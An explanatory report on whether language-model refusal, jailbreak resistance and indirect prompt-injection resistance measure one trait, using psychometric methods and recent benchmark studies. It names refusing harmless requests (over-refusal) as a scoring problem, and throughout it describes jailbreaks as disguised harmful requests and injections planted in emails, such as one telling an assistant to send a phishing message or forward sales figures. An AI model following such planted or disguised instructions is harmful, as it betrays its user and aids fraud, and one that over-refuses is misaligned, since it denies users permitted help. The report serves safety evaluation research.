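# Are refusal, jailbreak resistance and injection resistance one trait or several?

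## What are the three behaviours, and what would it mean for them to be one trait?

Large language models are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that write replies to the text they receive. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, as do agents, which also take actions such as sending email or browsing the web. Developers train the models to decline requests for help with crime and other serious harm, and to take instructions from the people they work for. Researchers commonly use three kinds of test to measure how well this training has worked. Tests of *direct refusal* measure whether a model declines a harmful request that the user states plainly. Tests of *jailbreak resistance* measure whether the model still declines when the user disguises the request to get past its training. Tests of *injection resistance* measure whether the model ignores instructions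 that a third party has planted in the emails, documents and web pages it reads while working for its user.

People call a model "safe" if it does well on any of these tests. Using the same word for all three suggests that they measure one trait, meaning a lasting property of the model that explains its scores on several tests. Psychologists have long asked whether one general ability explains people's scores in both vocabulary and arithmetic. The same kind of question matters for language models because a developer or buyer may see only one of the three scores and have to guess the other two.

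### One fraud, stated, disguised and planted

Suppose a user wants to pose as a bank and trick its customers into giving up their passwords. In the plain version, the user asks the model to write the fake message and says what it is for. The user is the adversary, and the harmful instruction is stated openly in the user's own message. The model only has to recognise that the fake message would hurt people. A safe response declines, and may also steer the user to something harmless, such as advice on spotting fake bank messages. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test from an industry consortium, counts that kind of redirection as safe too.

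Now suppose the model declines and the user tries again, this time with the fraud wrapped in a role-play, a cipher or a form for the model to fill in. The adversary is the same person and the instruction still arrives in the user's message, but the model has to recognise the old request under a new surface. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, write the disguise as a transformation T of a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse:

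P_jailbreak = T(P_harmful)

The attack succeeds if the model's response to P_jailbreak fulfils the intent of P_harmful. The judge therefore compares the response with the original request and isn't given the disguised one, whose wording may not resemble fraud at all.

The safe response is again to decline, though a model can give a harmless answer in other ways. A weak model may fail to decode the cipher and reply with something irrelevant. Maple and colleagues suspect this explains some of the low success rates for encoding attacks. They also note that a developer can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless text presented the same way. Either model would score well without recognising the fraud.

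In the planted version, the user has done nothing wrong. They ask an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one email, from a stranger, tells the assistant to write the bank message and send it to everyone in the address book. The stranger is the attacker. In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an application that joins the developer's standing instructions P, the user's input U and external information E into a single query, P + U + E, which the model answers. The attacker can change only E, and replaces it with E′, which contains the planted task and text meant to make the model put that task first.

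To resist an injection, the model has to recognise whose instruction it is reading. Recognising harm helps with the bank message, but it helps little when the planted instruction is to forward the latest sales figures, because a user could properly ask for that. This example comes from *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), the collected posts of the software developer who coined the term. The safe response is also different, because the assistant should finish the summary without following the planted instruction, and ideally warn the user. Refusing the whole job would stop the fraud but leave the user without a summary.

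Current models have trouble keeping sources of text apart. Applications label the parts of a query as coming from the system, the user or the model itself, but Willison (2026) takes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell to confirm that models cannot tell their own privileged text from untrusted input.

The term "prompt injection" also has a wider use. Willison coined it in 2022 for attacks that work because an application combines untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt, and the untrusted text can come from the user. In one of his examples, a translation app's user types an order to write a pirate poem instead. Others use the term even more broadly. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested ten small open models on 94 "prompt injection" and 73 jailbreak scenarios, and in both sets the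 attack was a prompt addressed directly to the model. From here on, injection means only the indirect kind, in which a third party plants the instruction in material the model reads for its user. When users type an attack themselves to get harmful help, it counts as a jailbreak attempt, even if the researchers called it something else.

### How responses become a score

A benchmark needs prompts, models to test, and a scorer, which is the rule, model or environment check that decides whether a response counts as safe. Maple and colleagues started with 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories such as violent crime, hate and privacy. They sent every request in plain form to eight models whose weights are public, then sent versions disguised with known jailbreak techniques. An automated panel of language models graded the responses from 0 to 2 on two scales: how far the response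 treated the harmful act as acceptable, and how much practical help it gave. In most categories a 2 on either scale made the response unsafe. The attack success rate is then a simple share:

attack success rate = unsafe responses to attack prompts ÷ all scored responses to attack prompts

Across the eight models it came to 18.65%, compared with 11.08% for unsafe responses to the plain requests. The team had favoured requests that at least two of twelve trial models answered unsafely and most of the others handled well, so neither figure is a rate for harmful requests in general.

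The scorer also made mistakes when checked against human labels, passing 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and flagging 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. The 37.9% rate cannot hold for the whole benchmark run, because the overall unsafe-response rate it returned was only 18.65%. Presumably the human-labelled responses were harder to judge than the rest. Maple and colleagues advise against reading the unsafe-response rates as precise estimates.

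The field has no standard definition of a successful jailbreak. Some studies count any response without an explicit refusal, while others require an answer that fulfils the harmful aim. Jaiswal and colleagues count partial help as a successful attack and an empty reply as safe. Cui and colleagues count an injection as successful when the response is relevant to the planted task and is not a refusal.

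Agent benchmarks add further complications. In AgentHarm, the user asks an agent to carry out multi-step harmful tasks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compute a model's AgentHarm safety as one minus the average share of the grading criteria it met, so an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails scores as safer than one that succeeds. InjecAgent tests injection resistance. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) describes it as 1,054 cases, each pairing an innocent user request with retrieved text that contains a malicious instruction. InjecAgent's attack success rate covers only outputs that the scorer can parse, and that share ranged from 38.7% to 100% among the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

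A model can also get a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) therefore measures both attack success and over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests that merely look toxic. It measures attack success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, both in plain form and under five jailbreak methods. Readers need the over-refusal measurement to distinguish a model that recognises fraud from one that refuses any request mentioning a bank.

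To find out whether two tests agree, researchers compare the order in which they place a group of models. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho). Rank the models from safest to least safe on each test, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and, if there are no ties, compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models. Identical orders give +1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders tend to land near 0. Suppose five models finish A, B, C, D, E on a refusal test and B, A, C, E, D on an injection test. Four of them have moved one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. That looks like strong agreement, but five models shuffled at random reach 0.8 or more one time in fifteen.

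Ranks suit safety scores because scorers differ in strictness. A stricter scorer may double every model's attack success rate without changing the models' order. But ρ does not reflect the size of the gaps between scores, so two models one rank apart may have almost the same score or differ by half the scale.

### Four rival answers

The three behaviours may reflect one general safety trait. If so, some models would be more careful than others across all three, and a model that refused the plain request for fraud would also tend to refuse the disguised one and ignore the one in the email.

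There could instead be two traits. Declining to help with harm would cover both of the dishonest user's attempts, and following instructions only from the right source would cover the stranger's email. A model could be good at one and poor at the other.

One can also argue that the three behaviours are separate traits, with jailbreak resistance distinct from direct refusal. Maple and colleagues call baseline safety and jailbreak robustness "related but separate system properties" because two models can refuse plain requests about equally often but differ greatly in how easily disguised requests get past them.

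The remaining possibility is that the three behaviours share a loose general tendency, but each also depends on its own skills and training. Developers who put more work into safety might then produce models that do somewhat better on all three.

In an ideal world, with many models and no measurement error, each answer would leave its own pattern of rank correlations:

| Answer | Direct refusal with jailbreak resistance | Direct refusal with injection resistance | Jailbreak resistance with injection resistance |
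|---|---|---|---|
| One general trait | High | High | High |
| Two traits | High | Near zero | Near zero |
| Three separate traits | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |
| General tendency with specific parts | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Random scoring errors pull correlations between the behaviours towards zero, and a shared test format can raise them, so the formal tests use more than one measure of each behaviour. Separate traits can also be correlated, in which case the difference between "three traits" and "a general tendency with specific parts" is a matter of degree.

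Whether the behaviours are one trait or several matters most to someone who has seen only a refusal score. For example, a company might be choosing a model for an email assistant. If there is one trait, the refusal score is a fair guide to how the model will handle a hostile email. If there are two, the score is a fair guide to how the model will treat a dishonest employee, but almost no guide to how it will handle the email. The question also matters for protective software. Willison warns that a product sold as a defence against prompt injection, but trained on jailbreaks, may catch disguised requests for dangerous recipes and miss an email that asks for the sales figures.

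Some models do well on one behaviour and badly on another. Wang and colleagues report AgentHarm and InjecAgent scores for the same 18 models, all released in 2024–25. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score, 0.89 out of 1, and the second-worst InjecAgent score, 0.32. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini came sixteenth on AgentHarm with 0.31 and fourth on InjecAgent with 0.89. A company that chose its email assistant on AgentHarm alone would have picked one of the models most vulnerable to injection. Part of the contrast may come from the scoring, since a small model that cannot finish a harmful task gets credit for safety, and two cases are weak evidence about the other sixteen.

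Scores can also diverge from one release to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but was the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Three months earlier, Anthropic had described Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable overall to its predecessor in handling harmful requests, but markedly better at resisting injection. Two releases from one company are not enough to decide between the four answers, and a general tendency with specific parts would be consistent with both. But someone who believed in a single trait and had seen only the refusal result for Mythos 5.1 would have wrongly expected its injection resistance to have fallen.

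## How can one tell whether several scores measure one trait?

Two test scores can correlate without measuring the same trait. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite Edward Thorndike's 1920 report that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voices. Thorndike thought this was unreasonably high and attributed it to a "halo effect", in which raters who liked a teacher rated everything about that teacher well. Tests of language models can have the same problem. If one grading model marks both a refusal test and a jailbreak test, and grades replies that open with an apology too leniently, models that often apologize will do well on both tests whether or not they are safe.

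### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske call every test a trait-method unit, because its score depends on both the trait it is meant to measure and the method used. A single correlation between two tests cannot show whether the trait or the method produced it. They therefore advise researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

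For direct refusal, jailbreak resistance and injection resistance, the two methods could be a chat setting and an agent setting. In chat, the planted instruction would sit in a document that the user pastes into the conversation. In the agent setting, it would sit in an email that the model opens by itself. That makes six tests and fifteen correlations between them. All the numbers in this table are invented:

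| | Refusal, chat | Jailbreak, chat | Injection, chat | Refusal, agent | Jailbreak, agent | Injection, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, chat | (0.85) | | | | | |
| Jailbreak, chat | 0.67 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Injection, chat | 0.31 | 0.31 | (0.85) | | | |
| Refusal, agent | **0.60** | 0.42 | 0.06 | (0.85) | | |
| Jailbreak, agent | 0.42 | **0.60** | 0.06 | 0.67 | (0.85) | |
| Injection, agent | 0.06 | 0.06 | **0.60** | 0.31 | 0.31 | (0.85) |

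The values in brackets are reliabilities. A reliability is the correlation between two attempts to measure the same trait by nearly the same method, for example with two equivalent sets of prompts. It makes sense to look at these first, because a test that gives inconsistent results cannot correlate strongly with any other measure.

The values in bold compare the same behaviour across the two settings. Campbell and Fiske's first requirement is that these values be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing, which is evidence of convergent validity. The values here are 0.60, so they meet it. If the chat and agent tests of injection resistance had not agreed, the reason could have been that neither test works, that only one does, or that injection resistance is not a single behaviour. In the last case, it would make little sense to ask whether injection resistance is the same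 trait as refusal, because there would be no single injection resistance to compare.

Discriminant validity requires each bold value to be higher than the correlations in its row and column between tests that share neither behaviour nor setting. Chat refusal's correlation of 0.60 with agent refusal passes, because chat refusal correlates only 0.42 with agent jailbreak resistance and 0.06 with agent injection resistance. Campbell and Fiske concede that this requirement may seem too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often failed it.

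A harder requirement is that each bold value exceed the correlations between *different* behaviours in the *same* setting. The bold value for injection resistance does, at 0.60 against 0.31. Those for refusal and jailbreak resistance do not, because these two behaviours correlate 0.67 within each setting. A model's refusal rate on plain requests in chat therefore predicts its chat jailbreak score better than its refusal rate as an agent. The last requirement is that the correlations between behaviours follow the same pattern throughout the table. Here they do, since refusal and jailbreak resistance are the most closely correlated pair whether or not the settings match.

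The table also shows the size of the method effect. Refusal and jailbreak resistance correlate at 0.67 when tested in the same setting and at 0.42 when tested in different settings. Refusal and injection resistance correlate at 0.31 in the same setting and 0.06 in different ones. Sharing a setting therefore adds 0.25 to both correlations. A team that ran all its tests in chat would have found the 0.31 correlation between refusal and injection resistance and might have mistaken it for a weak general safety trait. Agent tests that count failed attempts at harm as safe, as AgentHarm does, can mislead in the same way, because a model too weak to complete the tasks may look safe on every test.

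Method effects can be much larger than this in real data. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The full matrix suggests that the ratings mostly measured classmates' general opinion of a child, though someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

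What counts as a trait and what counts as a method depends on the question. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) treats categories of harm, such as fraud and privacy, as the traits and five safety benchmarks as the methods. Someone who believes in a single safety trait could also treat the plain, disguised and planted versions of a request as three methods of measuring that trait. The difference between refusal and injection resistance would then be a method effect. The numbers in the matrix are the same under either description, but for the one-trait view to hold, the correlations between behaviours must be high even when the settings differ.

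Existing benchmarks rarely form such a grid. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the approach by grouping benchmarks according to what their makers said they measured, then comparing the average correlation within groups with the average between groups. This uses published tests, but benchmarks in different groups may differ in topic, length and scorer as well as in the behaviour they test.

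Campbell and Fiske point out that researchers can show a measure of one trait to be distinct from measures of two others, but not from measures of every other trait. Tests that separate injection resistance from refusal could still fail to distinguish it from careful reading, for example.

### Correcting for noise

A low correlation may only mean that the tests are noisy. Spearman's correction, named after the psychologist Charles Spearman, estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable:

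r_corrected = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between tests x and y, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities. In the schoolchildren's data, the courtesy ratings had a reliability of 0.82 and the word-association test only 0.28. The correction raises their correlation from 0.13 to 0.13 / √(0.82 × 0.28), or 0.27. It also raises the correlation between rated courtesy and rated honesty from 0.74 to 0.91. Noise explains part of the poor agreement between the two courtesy measures, but even after correction, rated courtesy correlates much more strongly with rated honesty than with the word-association test.

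The correction removes random error but not method effects. The invented matrix is based on a correlation of 0.70 between the underlying traits of refusal and jailbreak resistance. For tests in different settings, the formula gives 0.42 / 0.85, or 0.49, which is too low. For tests in the same setting, it gives 0.67 / 0.85, or 0.79, which is too high. This happens because a setting affects both halves of a test in the same way, so the reliability figure includes the effect of the setting as well as the trait. Dividing 0.42 by the bold value, 0.60, gives a better estimate here, 0.70, but this only works if the researchers have tested each behaviour in both settings.

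If the reliabilities are underestimates, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. The formula was derived for ordinary correlations, so it is an approximation when used with rank correlations.

### What each of the four answers predicts

Factor analysis starts from an explicit guess about where scores come from. In the one-factor model, each model's score on a test is

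score = loading × trait + method effect + error

A test's loading is how strongly its score depends on the trait. If all the scores are standardised (rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1) and two tests share no method, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. For example, two tests with loadings of 0.77 should have a correlation of about 0.60. Two tests that share a method will correlate more strongly than their loadings predict, because the method effect adds to both scores.

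The invented matrix follows this equation, except that each behaviour has its own trait. The trait accounts for 60% of the variance in every score, the setting for 25% and random error for the remaining 15%. Keeping those shares but changing how the traits relate puts numbers on the pattern that each of the four answers predicts:

| Answer | Same behaviour, different settings | Refusal with jailbreak resistance, different settings | Either one with injection resistance, different settings | Added when the setting is the same |
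|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general trait | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Two traits | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Three separate traits | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| General tendency with specific parts | 0.60 | 0.30, for example | 0.30, for example | 0.25 |

If there is one trait, changing the behaviour tested does not reduce the agreement between tests. For example, a chat refusal test agrees with an agent injection test as well as it does with an agent refusal test. The invented matrix, with values of 0.42 and 0.06, is closest to the row for two traits but matches no row exactly, because refusal and jailbreak resistance are only partly the same.

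The table assumes that all the tests are equally good, which will rarely be true. Suppose there is one trait but the injection tests are poor measures of it, with loadings of 0.4. Refusal would then correlate only about 0.31 with injection resistance across settings, and a reader might conclude that injection resistance is a separate trait. But the two injection tests would correlate even less with each other, at 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If there were two traits and the tests were good, the injection tests would correlate more strongly with each other than with the refusal tests. Researchers need at least two injection tests to tell these cases apart.

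### Counting factors

When researchers have many scores and no firm theory, they often ask how many factors they need to explain the data. They usually start with the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance across models that a weighted sum of the six standardised test scores can have when the squared weights add up to 1. The second is the largest variance that another such sum can have if it is uncorrelated with the first sum, and so on. Six tests give six eigenvalues, which add up to 6. All six would be 1 if the tests were uncorrelated, and the first would be 6 and the others 0 if the tests were perfectly correlated.

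The eigenvalues of the invented matrix are 2.90, 1.39, 0.90, 0.51, 0.15 and 0.15. An old rule of thumb keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, but in any finite sample the largest eigenvalues exceed 1 by chance, even when the tests have nothing in common.

Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed comparing the eigenvalues with those from random data instead, a method now called parallel analysis. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes a typical version. Researchers generate 100 tables of random numbers, each with as many rows and columns as the real data, and compute the eigenvalues of each. They compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest from each random table, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. They keep a factor as long as its eigenvalue exceeds the average of the matching random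 values or, for a stricter test, their 95th percentile.

With six tests and twenty models, the two largest eigenvalues from random data average roughly 1.9 and 1.4. In the invented data, the first factor's eigenvalue is well above its random average, but the second's, at 1.39, is not, so parallel analysis would probably keep only one factor. With two hundred models, the random averages fall to about 1.2 and 1.1, so it would keep both. Finding only one factor among twenty models is therefore weak evidence that there is only one trait.

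The first factor can also look more general than it is. In the invented data, the underlying injection trait correlates only 0.10 with the other two traits. Yet the first factor accounts for 48% of the variance (2.90 out of 6) and correlates positively with all six tests, at 0.79 for the refusal and jailbreak tests and 0.45 for the injection tests, so it could easily be mistaken for a general safety trait. Much of its apparent generality comes from the shared settings. Parallel analysis does not reveal this, because it discards the factor that contrasts chat with agent tests, which has an eigenvalue of only 0.90.

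### Predicting individual answers

A benchmark score adds up hundreds of responses and throws away the pattern among them. Item response models use the pattern. Desai and colleagues use the simplest kind, with one parameter per test item, to compare benchmarks in pairs. For language model *m* and item *i*, the probability of a correct response (here, a safe one) is

P(Y_mi = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_m − b_i)))

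where θ_m is the model's trait level and b_i is the item's difficulty. A model with a trait level of 1 has a 73% chance of responding safely to an item of difficulty 0, and a 27% chance on an item of difficulty 2.

Desai and colleagues fit this equation to each pair of benchmarks in two ways: a shared version, in which each language model has one θ for both benchmarks, and a separate version, in which it has a θ for each. Suppose a language model has a trait level of 2 for refusal and −1 for injection resistance, and all items have difficulty 0. The separate version predicts 88% safe responses on the refusal test and 27% on the injection test. The shared version fits a single θ of about 0.3, so it predicts 57% on both.

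The separate version has more numbers to adjust, so it would fit the data better even if there were only one trait. To make the comparison fair, Desai and colleagues hide a random 20% of the responses, fit both versions to the rest and see which one predicts the hidden responses better. They measure this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They repeat the procedure over ten random splits and report

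ΔAUC = AUC (separate traits) − AUC (shared trait)

A value near zero means that one trait predicts the responses about as well as two. A clearly positive value means that knowing each model's level on both traits improves the predictions. The value depends on whether the same models do well on both benchmarks, not on whether one benchmark is harder overall, because the item difficulties account for that.

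A near-zero ΔAUC does not prove that there is one trait, because two distinct traits that happen to rise and fall together among the tested models would give the same result. The equation also assumes that every item depends on the trait equally strongly, and that a higher trait level never makes a correct response less likely. Desai and colleagues had to reverse the scoring of some benchmarks that ran opposite to the rest before the shared version could describe them.

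### Why a factor need not be a cause

Even if all these methods pointed to a single factor, that would not show that models contain one trait, such as caution, that produces all three behaviours, as VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022) explain in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*. A factor summarises how scores vary together, and many different causes can produce the same correlations. For example, developers with large safety teams might train their models separately against harmful requests, jailbreaks and injections. Their models would then do well on all three tests, and a strong factor would appear, even if the three kinds of training had nothing in common inside the model. The factor may also reflect some other property of the models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main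 factor in capability benchmarks is often a proxy for model size.

Item response models also cannot distinguish a trait that causes the responses from a mere combination of those responses, because they work from correlations. Stenner, Burdick and Stone make this point in *Formative and Reflective Models* about Rasch models, the one-parameter kind.

But the causal reading does make a prediction that researchers can check. If something changes the scores *only* by changing the trait, each score must move in proportion to its loading:

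change in score i / loading i = change in score j / loading j

Suppose a refusal test has a loading of 0.8 on the shared trait and an injection test has a loading of 0.4. If new training raises refusal by 0.6 standard deviations through that trait, it should raise injection resistance by 0.3. If injection resistance does not change, the shared trait cannot be the only route from training to behaviour, however well the factor fitted the original correlations. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied this kind of test to data on respondents' answers to a well-known life satisfaction questionnaire and their later deaths. They found strong evidence against the idea that all the causal effects run through a single underlying satisfaction trait.

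A correlation between scores is enough for some purposes but not others. A buyer who wants to guess a new model's injection score from its refusal score only needs the correlation to hold for that model. A developer who hopes that refusal training will also protect against injections needs refusal and injection resistance to have a common cause.

### When the parts of a score need not agree

The discussion so far treats the scores as effects of a trait, as a fever is an effect of an infection. Psychologists call such measures reflective. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, note that factor analysis and item response theory both assume measures are reflective, and that this is sometimes wrong. For example, losing a job, getting divorced and moving house all add to a person's exposure to stress. There is no reason to expect people who move house to also get divorced,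 so a stress measure that includes both events would not be defective if they were uncorrelated.

A composite is simpler still. It is a weighted sum of its parts, such as

safety score = w₁ × refusal + w₂ × jailbreak resistance + w₃ × injection resistance

where whoever designs the score chooses the weights w. The parts do not have to share a cause or even a concept. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five separate signs that need not correlate, and suggest that some safety concepts may be like this. If so, weak correlations between refusal and injection tests would count against the idea of one trait, but they would not make either test, or a combined score, invalid.

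Dropping one of several tests from a good reflective measure makes the result noisier but leaves its meaning more or less intact. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns that dropping a part of a composite can change what it measures. A composite score can also hide large differences between models. One model might score 0.95 for refusal, 0.80 for jailbreak resistance and 0.35 for injection resistance, and another 0.70 for all three. With equal weights both get 0.70, but the first would be a much worse choice for reading email from strangers because its injection resistance is so low.

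### A study that crosses everything

To answer the question properly, researchers would need to test the same models on the same harmful goals throughout. If the refusal test asks for bomb recipes and the injection test tries to steal passwords, a low correlation may come from the difference in topic rather than from how the goal reached the model. An ideal study would therefore present each goal in plain, disguised and planted form, both in chat and in an agent setting. In the bank fraud example, the chat model would only have to write the fake message, while the agent could also send it.

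At least two scorers should then judge every response. One could be a program that checks for concrete signs of harm, such as a specified link in the reply or a message in the outbox. The other could be a language model that compares the response with the original goal. Three forms of delivery, two settings and two scorers give twelve scores per model, and 66 correlations between pairs of scores. The cleanest test of convergent validity is the correlation between scores that share a behaviour but neither a setting nor a scorer. If scores that share none of the three correlated just as strongly, that would strongly support one general trait.

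Harmless planted goals, such as forwarding the sales figures, are an essential control. If a model ignores every planted instruction to commit fraud but follows the harmless ones, its good score on harmful injections measures refusal rather than injection resistance. If refusal correlated with resistance to harmful planted goals but not to harmless ones, recognising harm would explain the link. If it correlated equally with both, a broader trait would be more plausible. Researchers should also check that the model does the same harmless tasks when the user asks for them directly. Otherwise, a model that cannot forward a file, or refuses to, would get a perfect score for ignoring instructions to forward one.

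The goals would have to vary in difficulty, because when nearly all models refuse nearly everything, refusal scores vary too little to correlate much with any other score. Campbell and Fiske warn that this is especially misleading when it affects some traits more than others. If plain requests were too easy to refuse and injections were not too easy to resist, refusal would look unrelated to injection resistance only because the refusal scores were nearly all high. Two equivalent sets of goals would give each score's reliability, which limits how strongly it can correlate with the others.

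Khan and Hadfield-Menell carried out one part of this design. They ran the prompts from five benchmarks on 13 open models and had the scorers from all five benchmarks judge every response. They generated each response once and reused it, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts came from the scoring, not from chance variation in what the model wrote. They did not vary whether a goal was stated plainly, disguised or delivered through a third party.

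## Do tests of refusal agree with one another?

If direct refusal is a trait, different tests of it should rank models in roughly the same order. This has to be checked before comparing refusal with jailbreak or injection resistance. If two refusal tests rank models differently, a low correlation between one of them and an injection test could be due to the choice of refusal test.

### One format and one scorer

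*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) offers the best case for a single trait. It uses MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages. Despite its name, MultiJail mainly tests direct refusal, because most of the prompts state the harm openly and translation disguises it only slightly, if at all. One prompt, for example, asks how to hot-wire a car without setting off the alarm. The team sent every prompt ten times to each of 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and had GPT-5.2 grade the 1.9 million responses.

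The first eigenvalue of the resulting data was 7.37 times the second, and the team treated data as one-dimensional if this ratio exceeded 3. The prompts covered 18 kinds of harm, from theft to self-harm, and models that refused one kind generally refused the others. After allowing for the general factor, the team found almost no leftover correlation between prompts on the same topic (0.027 on average, against 0.004 for prompts on different topics). They conclude that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism, though a factor analysis of scores cannot establish one. They support this conclusion with research that traced refusal to a single direction inside models.

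The ratio was only 3.31 on a second dataset, XSafety, and Zhang and colleagues call one-dimensionality borderline there. Much of the drop could be noise, because they sent each XSafety prompt only once. In data they simulated with exactly one factor, the first component captured 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten. The lower ratio is therefore weak evidence for a second trait.

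A bigger problem is that the 61 configurations come from only 16 base models, most of them run at several temperatures (a setting that controls how random the responses are). Two configurations of the same model differed by only 0.044 in estimated safety, on average, while different models with nearly equal failure rates differed by 0.465. Testing up to four configurations of a model makes its estimate more precise but does not add another model to the sample. The team refitted their model with one configuration of each base model and got almost the same safety ranking, which supports the ranking, but they do not report the eigenvalue ratio for the smaller set.

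The 16 models also include two very permissive ones. Zhang and colleagues put the average safety level of xAI's non-reasoning Grok models at −0.36, compared with 0.92 across all configurations, and the worst Grok configuration gave unsafe responses 28% of the time. No configuration from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek exceeded 7%. If a couple of models fail on every topic and the rest rarely fail, the first factor will be large even if the small differences among the rest have no common pattern.

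Every prompt also had the same format and the same scorer, GPT-5.2. The scorer seems to have been good, since two human evaluators agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdicts on 93% and 97% of a sample. The study supports the claim that refusal carries over from one harmful topic to another when the rest of the test stays the same. Because the study used only one format, it cannot show whether a model that refuses in that format also refuses in another.

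### Several kinds of request in one benchmark

Even with the same scorer, refusal can split into separate traits if the requests are different enough. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard with four datasets that might plausibly measure refusal. Three were nearly useless for comparing models because the average model passed 92% to 94% of the items. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 67%, had enough variation to analyse.

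About half of HarmBench's items are direct harmful requests, a quarter put the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses that 81 language models gave to 398 items, then tested how well item response models with different numbers of traits predicted the hidden ones. They measured error by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time would give 0.69. The best version with one trait reached 0.322. Giving each language model separate levels for direct, scenario and copyright items reduced the error to 0.258.

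Splitting the items into seven topics of harm instead gave 0.255, which is hardly any better. Both splits put the copyright items in their own group, so these items may account for much of the improvement. That would make sense, since developers have different reasons for stopping a model from reciting a novel than for stopping it from explaining how to make a nerve agent. It would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found a single factor, because MultiJail has no copyright category.

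### Ten benchmarks under one label

Desai and colleagues studied a much wider range of tests. Their 53 models came from 31 model families and, where the size is public, ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. They began with 56 benchmarks and dropped eight, four because the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones and four because models lost marks for the format of their answers. Of the 48 that remained, they classified ten as tests of refusal:

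| Refusal benchmark | What the model receives | Scorer |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | A classifier made for HarmBench |
| SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests | A language model fine-tuned for SORRY-Bench |
| WildGuardTest | Harmful prompts from a moderation test | The WildGuard classifier |
| OR-Bench, XSTest and SGXSTest (three benchmarks) | The unsafe prompts from three tests of over-refusal | Qwen3-30B, a general language model |
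| XSafety (two benchmarks) | Harmful prompts in English; the same in German, French and Spanish | Qwen3-30B |
| SG-Bench, jailbreak task | Disguised harmful requests | The LlamaGuard classifier |
| SG-Bench, multiple choice | A choice between two options | Exact match with the right option |

None of the 56 benchmarks tests indirect injection. The team also excluded tasks with more than one turn to save computing time, which rules out most tests of agents. The SG-Bench jailbreak task counts as a refusal test here, so the "refusal" label covers both refusal and jailbreak resistance, which this report treats separately.

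The rank correlations between these ten benchmarks varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, agreed much more consistently. Averaged over all concepts, the correlation was 0.29 higher between benchmarks of the same capability than between benchmarks of the same safety concept. The gap was larger among models released from October 2024 onward (0.38) than among older ones (0.21), so old and weak models are not the cause.

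The results for individual prompts are less discouraging. For pairs of refusal benchmarks, the separate version of Desai and colleagues' item response model improved prediction accuracy (AUC) by only 0.021 over the shared version. The average improvement was 0.032 for all pairs with the same safety concept and 0.012 for pairs with the same capability concept. By this measure, refusal is more coherent than most safety concepts.

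But two benchmarks can rank models very differently even when the gain in AUC is small. Whether a response is safe depends heavily on the prompt, and both versions already account for each prompt's difficulty, so better information about the models can add only a little. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt and its language alone predicted safe responses with an AUC of 0.894, compared with 0.701 for the model alone.

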